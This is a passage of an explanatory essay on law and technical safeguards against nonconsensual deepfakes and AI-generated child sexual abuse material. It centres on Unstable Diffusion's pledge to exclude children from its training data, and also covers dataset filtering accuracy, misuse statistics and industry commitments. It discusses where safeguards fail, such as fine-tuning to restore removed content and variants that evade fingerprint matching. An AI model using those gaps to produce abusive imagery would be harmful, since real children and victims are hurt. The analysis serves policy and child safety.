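The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law on 19 May 2025. Under the Act, publishing a digital forgery of an adult can bring up to two years in prison if the person did not consent to its publication and had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in public or commercially. The image must also not be a matter of public concern, and the publisher must have intended or caused harm. Agreeing to the creation of an image does not count as agreeing to its publication.

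This Act makes it a crime to publish a forgery, but not to make one and keep it. A member who posted a realistic fake in a Discord server with hundreds of thousands of users would almost certainly have published it. An image-generating website that returns the same picture to one paying customer may not have published it. Congress did not define the word, so courts will have to decide.

Since May 2026 the Act has also required websites that host users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces this part of the law, confirmed in guidance that it covers deepfakes (Hays Post, *FTC*, 2026). The commission sent warning letters to a dozen websites that May (Newsroom America, 2026). But the requirement to remove copies covers only identical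 ones, which leaves a gap that Gupta described in 2022. Platforms often find copies by comparing digital fingerprints, and a generator can produce any number of variations whose fingerprints don't match, so the victim may have to report each one.

Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, calls nonconsensual imagery a serious and gendered harm but criticizes the Act's removal duty and calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". The Act's wording partly supports the worry that sites will remove lawful speech. A site risks a federal penalty if it misses the removal deadline but is immune from claims if it removes a lawful image in good faith, so a cautious site will remove nearly everything people report.

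Victims can't sue under the TAKE IT DOWN Act itself. A 2022 law lets people sue over real intimate images, but whether it covers forgeries is unsettled, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*. LeoDex's *TAKE IT DOWN Act becomes law*, a weak source, reports that the Senate passed a bill in January 2026 to create a right to sue over forgeries, and that the first conviction under the Act followed in April. In June the Justice Department seized websites that had published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

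Some states have targeted the tools instead. Minnesota passed a law against "nudification" technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. Masnick (2026), who writes about technology law at Techdirt, thinks people should shun such apps but considers the statute far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. Arkansas took a narrower approach in 2025, allowing its attorney general to sue the provider or developer of an image generator used to make deepfakes if the company lacked "reasonable safeguards". That standard doesn't require the perfect moderation that Hendrycks thought impossible. A company with Unstable Diffusion's bug would have to explain how long its filter had been off and how it found out.

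## The risk of sexualized images of minors

Objections to explicit pictures of real adults mostly depend on whether the person consented. The objection to sexualized images of minors doesn't, because a child can't consent. Unstable Diffusion accepted this, at least in public, and one of its administrators said that the Discord server blocked requests for child pornography. It is much less certain that a generator built for pornography can enforce such a rule.

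Police, charities and technology companies call the illegal images child sexual abuse material (CSAM). *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) quotes the US definition, a "visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct" that involves someone under 18. "Sexualized" is broader, since a picture can present a child in a sexual way without showing explicit conduct. A service's rules may therefore forbid more than the law does.

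Generated images can do harm even when nobody abused a child to make them. Some show real children, whose reputation and mental health suffer, and some show survivors of earlier abuse. Realistic fakes also make it harder to rescue children. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* compares finding a child in danger to finding a needle in a haystack, and says generated images make the haystack bigger.

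### Why removing illegal images is not enough

The obvious precaution is to remove illegal images from the training data, but Stable Diffusion's makers had not fully done so. Fortune (2023) reported in December that Stanford researchers had found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in a public dataset used to train the model. GZERO Media (2024) later put the number at 1,679, or roughly one in three million of the dataset's more than five billion links. Stable Diffusion's training used fewer than half of those links and may not have included all of the illegal images.

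Even one such image is too many, because it records a real crime. But removing them all would not have made the model safe, because an image model can combine things it learned separately. If its training data includes zebras and teapots, it can draw a teapot with zebra stripes, even if nobody has ever photographed one. Similarly, a model trained on ordinary family pictures and legal pornography may be able to produce sexualized images of children.

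Ordinary NSFW material also far outnumbers the illegal material. It's FOSS's *Stable Diffusion vs Unstable Diffusion* puts the share of NSFW content in Stability AI's dataset at 2.9%, which would be about 58 million out of two billion images.

The definition of CSAM has two parts, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. Creţu and colleagues conclude that a developer who wants to prevent a model from combining them has to remove at least one from the training data. Removing either one also removes the illegal images, which contain both.

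### Children or sexual content

Emad Mostaque had reached the same conclusion by the time Stability AI released the filtered Stable Diffusion 2.0. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote on Discord, according to The Decoder, adding that developers had to get rid of one or the other. He denied that the company objected to NSFW images as such, and said none of his critics had given an understandable reason for publishing a model that contained both.

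Unstable Diffusion's campaign attacked that release as "neutered", but the group did not dispute the reasoning behind it. According to Kotaku, the group wrote in its ethics guidelines that it planned to "exclude all children from our datasets" so as to "eliminate the possibility of abuse using our API". (An API lets other software send requests to a company's servers.) That reason makes sense only if a model trained without images of children can't sexualize them, which is Mostaque's premise. The two sides disagreed about what to leave out, because Stability AI wanted a general-purpose model, which needs to draw families and classrooms but not pornography, while a pornography generator doesn't need to draw children.

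So the group had a real answer to Mostaque's challenge. The child-safety organizations Thorn and All Tech Is Human have since recommended the same measure: removing children from datasets that include adult sexual content.

Sources disagree about whether images of children or sexual images are easier to remove. Creţu and colleagues consider "child" the clearer category, because people disagree about what counts as sexually explicit. But Metaphysic, a company that makes AI video for film studios, told Thorn that its software recognized sexual content with about 95% accuracy and had more trouble estimating ages, according to Portnoff (2025), in *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*. Both could be right, because "under 18" is a precise definition, but a 17-year-old may look just like a 19-year-old in a photograph.

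Stability AI's choice didn't work perfectly either. Researchers later showed that the 2.x models could still produce sexually explicit images. Mostaque also noted that users could fine-tune NSFW content back in, which weakened his own argument, because their models would then have the combination of children and NSFW content that he said an open model must not contain. An open model trained without images of children has the same weakness, because users could fine-tune those back in.

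### Could the group keep its promise?

A promise about a new dataset covers only what a model learns from that dataset. If Unstable Diffusion started with Stable Diffusion and trained it further, the finished model would keep much of what it had learned from Stability AI's training, including what children look like, even if the later training included no images of children.

Most of the evidence suggests that the group started from Stable Diffusion. It's FOSS describes the group's work as an expansion of Stability AI's first model, with volunteers recruited to build an additional NSFW dataset. Version 2.0 would have been no safer as a starting point. Stability AI had removed sexual content from the training data but kept images of children, so adding pornography would have combined the two again.

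The Kickstarter model may have been different. The Decoder reported that the group wanted to break away from the basic Stable Diffusion model, and a model trained entirely from scratch would have no earlier training to undo. But the $25,000 budget and a dataset less than a twenty-fifth the size of Stable Diffusion's suggest that the group was more likely to train an existing model further. The campaign text quoted in the press does not make clear whether the group planned to start from scratch.

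Even if the group had started from scratch, it would have had to find every image of a child in its data to exclude "all children". Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 automated methods, and the best one detected 94% of the images that showed a child. At that rate, a filter would miss 60,000 of every one million such images.

People could check the images instead. At two seconds each, 75 million images would take one person about 42,000 hours, or some 20 years of full-time work. That is too much for a small staff, but a community of 400,000 members could do it if each spent about six minutes. Volunteers would disagree about ages, and no available account shows that the group organized such a review.

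Creţu and colleagues conclude that, with current methods, filtering children out of training data gives limited protection when a company keeps its model closed and none when it publishes the weights. Unstable Diffusion's ethics guidelines referred to abuse "using our API", where the company could supplement a filtered dataset with checks on requests and finished images. But the campaign also promised open-source models, which people could run at home without the API. The pledge to exclude children, even if sincere, would have done very little to stop those users from making sexualized images of minors.

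### Drawn characters

About a third of the planned training set was anime and cosplay, which makes "all children" harder to define. A person in a photograph has a real age, even if viewers can't tell what it is, but a drawn character has only the age its creator gives it, if any. Anime artists often draw adults with large eyes, small noses and smooth faces, so a character whose official age is 25 may look 14.

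The group has not said in its published statements whether it went by characters' official ages or by their appearance. Using official ages would have left in many characters who look like children, while using appearance would have removed much of the anime that its users wanted. Creţu and colleagues count drawn and painted children as children because a model can learn a child's shape from an artwork and give it realistic skin. By that reasoning, a lenient rule for cartoons also weakens the protection for photographs.

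Many countries criminalize photographic images that reproduce the likeness of real children, but they differ in how they treat fictional ones. Japan banned possession of child pornography in 2014 but exempted manga and anime. In England and Wales, a 2009 law prohibits possession of certain pornographic drawings of children. The test is the predominant impression an image gives, so a character who looks like a child can count as one despite some adult features. In the United States, the Supreme Court struck down a broad ban on virtual child pornography in 2002. Congress replaced it the next year with a law that covers obscene drawings and cartoons, whether or not the child exists. A picture could therefore be legal for the user who requested it but illegal for a member in another country who saved a copy.

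The legal status of realistic generated images is less uncertain. "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM," the deputy attorney general said in the US Department of Justice's *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors*, which announced the arrest of a Wisconsin man in 2024. Prosecutors said he had made about 13,000 images with Stable Diffusion and add-ons to it. GZERO Media called it the first federal case over entirely AI-generated material and said the legal status of such images was an open question at the time. The reports on the case don't mention Unstable Diffusion.

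Discord, which hosted the group's server, had the stricter rule. Its *Teen and Child Safety Policy Explainer* (2024) forbids any text or media, "real or generated", that portrays children in a sexual manner. Discord permanently bans users who post such material and may also act against accounts that are merely present in a server devoted to it. The policy has no exception for drawings, but it doesn't explain how moderators should judge a character's age.

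### What is on record

No known prosecution, news investigation or charity report names Unstable Diffusion's own service as the source of sexual images of minors. When Reddit banned the group's forum, it cited a rule about nonconsensual intimate media, not one about children.

This carries some weight for the Discord server, because the server was large, outsiders such as Ned Beauman spent time in it, and members who posted such images openly risked losing both their accounts and the server. It carries less weight for images that users generated privately on the website. Outsiders can't simply test whether a generator will produce sexualized images of minors, because making them is itself a crime. Even Stability AI promises to test its own models only "within the bounds of law".

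Bellingcat's *OpenDream Claims to be an AI Art Platform* (2024) documented a case at another image generator. People had used OpenDream to make CSAM for months, and the results stayed on the site's public pages with no apparent moderation. Bellingcat could establish this because the images were public. A service that keeps its users' images private could have the same problem without outsiders noticing.

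The best published figures on attempted misuse of a hosted generator come from Civitai. Portnoff reports that between April 2024 and January 2025 it detected 252,511 prompts that broke its child-safety rules, or 0.027% of all requests. Staff confirmed 178 finished images as AI-generated CSAM and reported them to the authorities. The real number was probably higher, since Civitai put the accuracy of its image detectors at only 75% to 80%. Unstable Diffusion has published no count. If its users broke such rules at the same rate as Civitai's, and each of the 500,000 images a day that Arman Chaudhry claimed took one request, his service would have received about 135 such requests a day. This figure is only an illustration, since the actual rate may have been higher or lower.

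The problem is growing fast across the internet. The Internet Watch Foundation, the British charity, assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as CSAM in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). That is nearly three times the 2025 monthly rate. Most of the images showed girls, and most of the children appeared to be between seven and 13, though the charity's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026) reports that some were under two. The charity's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives an earlier, larger figure of 8,029 for 2025, but it includes videos, so it can't be compared with the 2026 count.

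These totals cover only what analysts found, and none of them is specific to Unstable Diffusion. The reporting does link the underlying model, Stable Diffusion, to this material. In 2023 Fortune described the model as a tool that producers of the material favoured.

### What other developers have promised

In April 2024 ten companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Stability AI and Civitai, signed child-safety commitments that Thorn and All Tech Is Human had drawn up. The image-generation company Invoke joined in July. Unstable Diffusion is not on Portnoff's list of signatories.

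In its version, Stability AI promises to keep depictions of children separate from adult sexual content in its training data, the principle Mostaque had stated on Discord, and to report any CSAM it finds. It also promises to test models before hosting them and to check both users' requests and the resulting images. Unstable Diffusion's known pledges cover two of these measures, excluding children from training data and blocking requests.

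The commitments are voluntary, and the companies report on their own progress. Thorn says it has not audited their reports. Even so, Metaphysic admitted that it had not yet begun regular child-safety testing of its models, and Civitai admitted that it had not started work on a reliable way to mark images as AI-generated.

Pandey reports that it is now illegal in Britain to adapt an AI model to create CSAM or to distribute such a model, and that developing one carries up to five years in prison. As she describes it, the offence concerns models designed for abuse. It would be much harder to prosecute the maker of a general pornography generator who tried to exclude children but did so badly.
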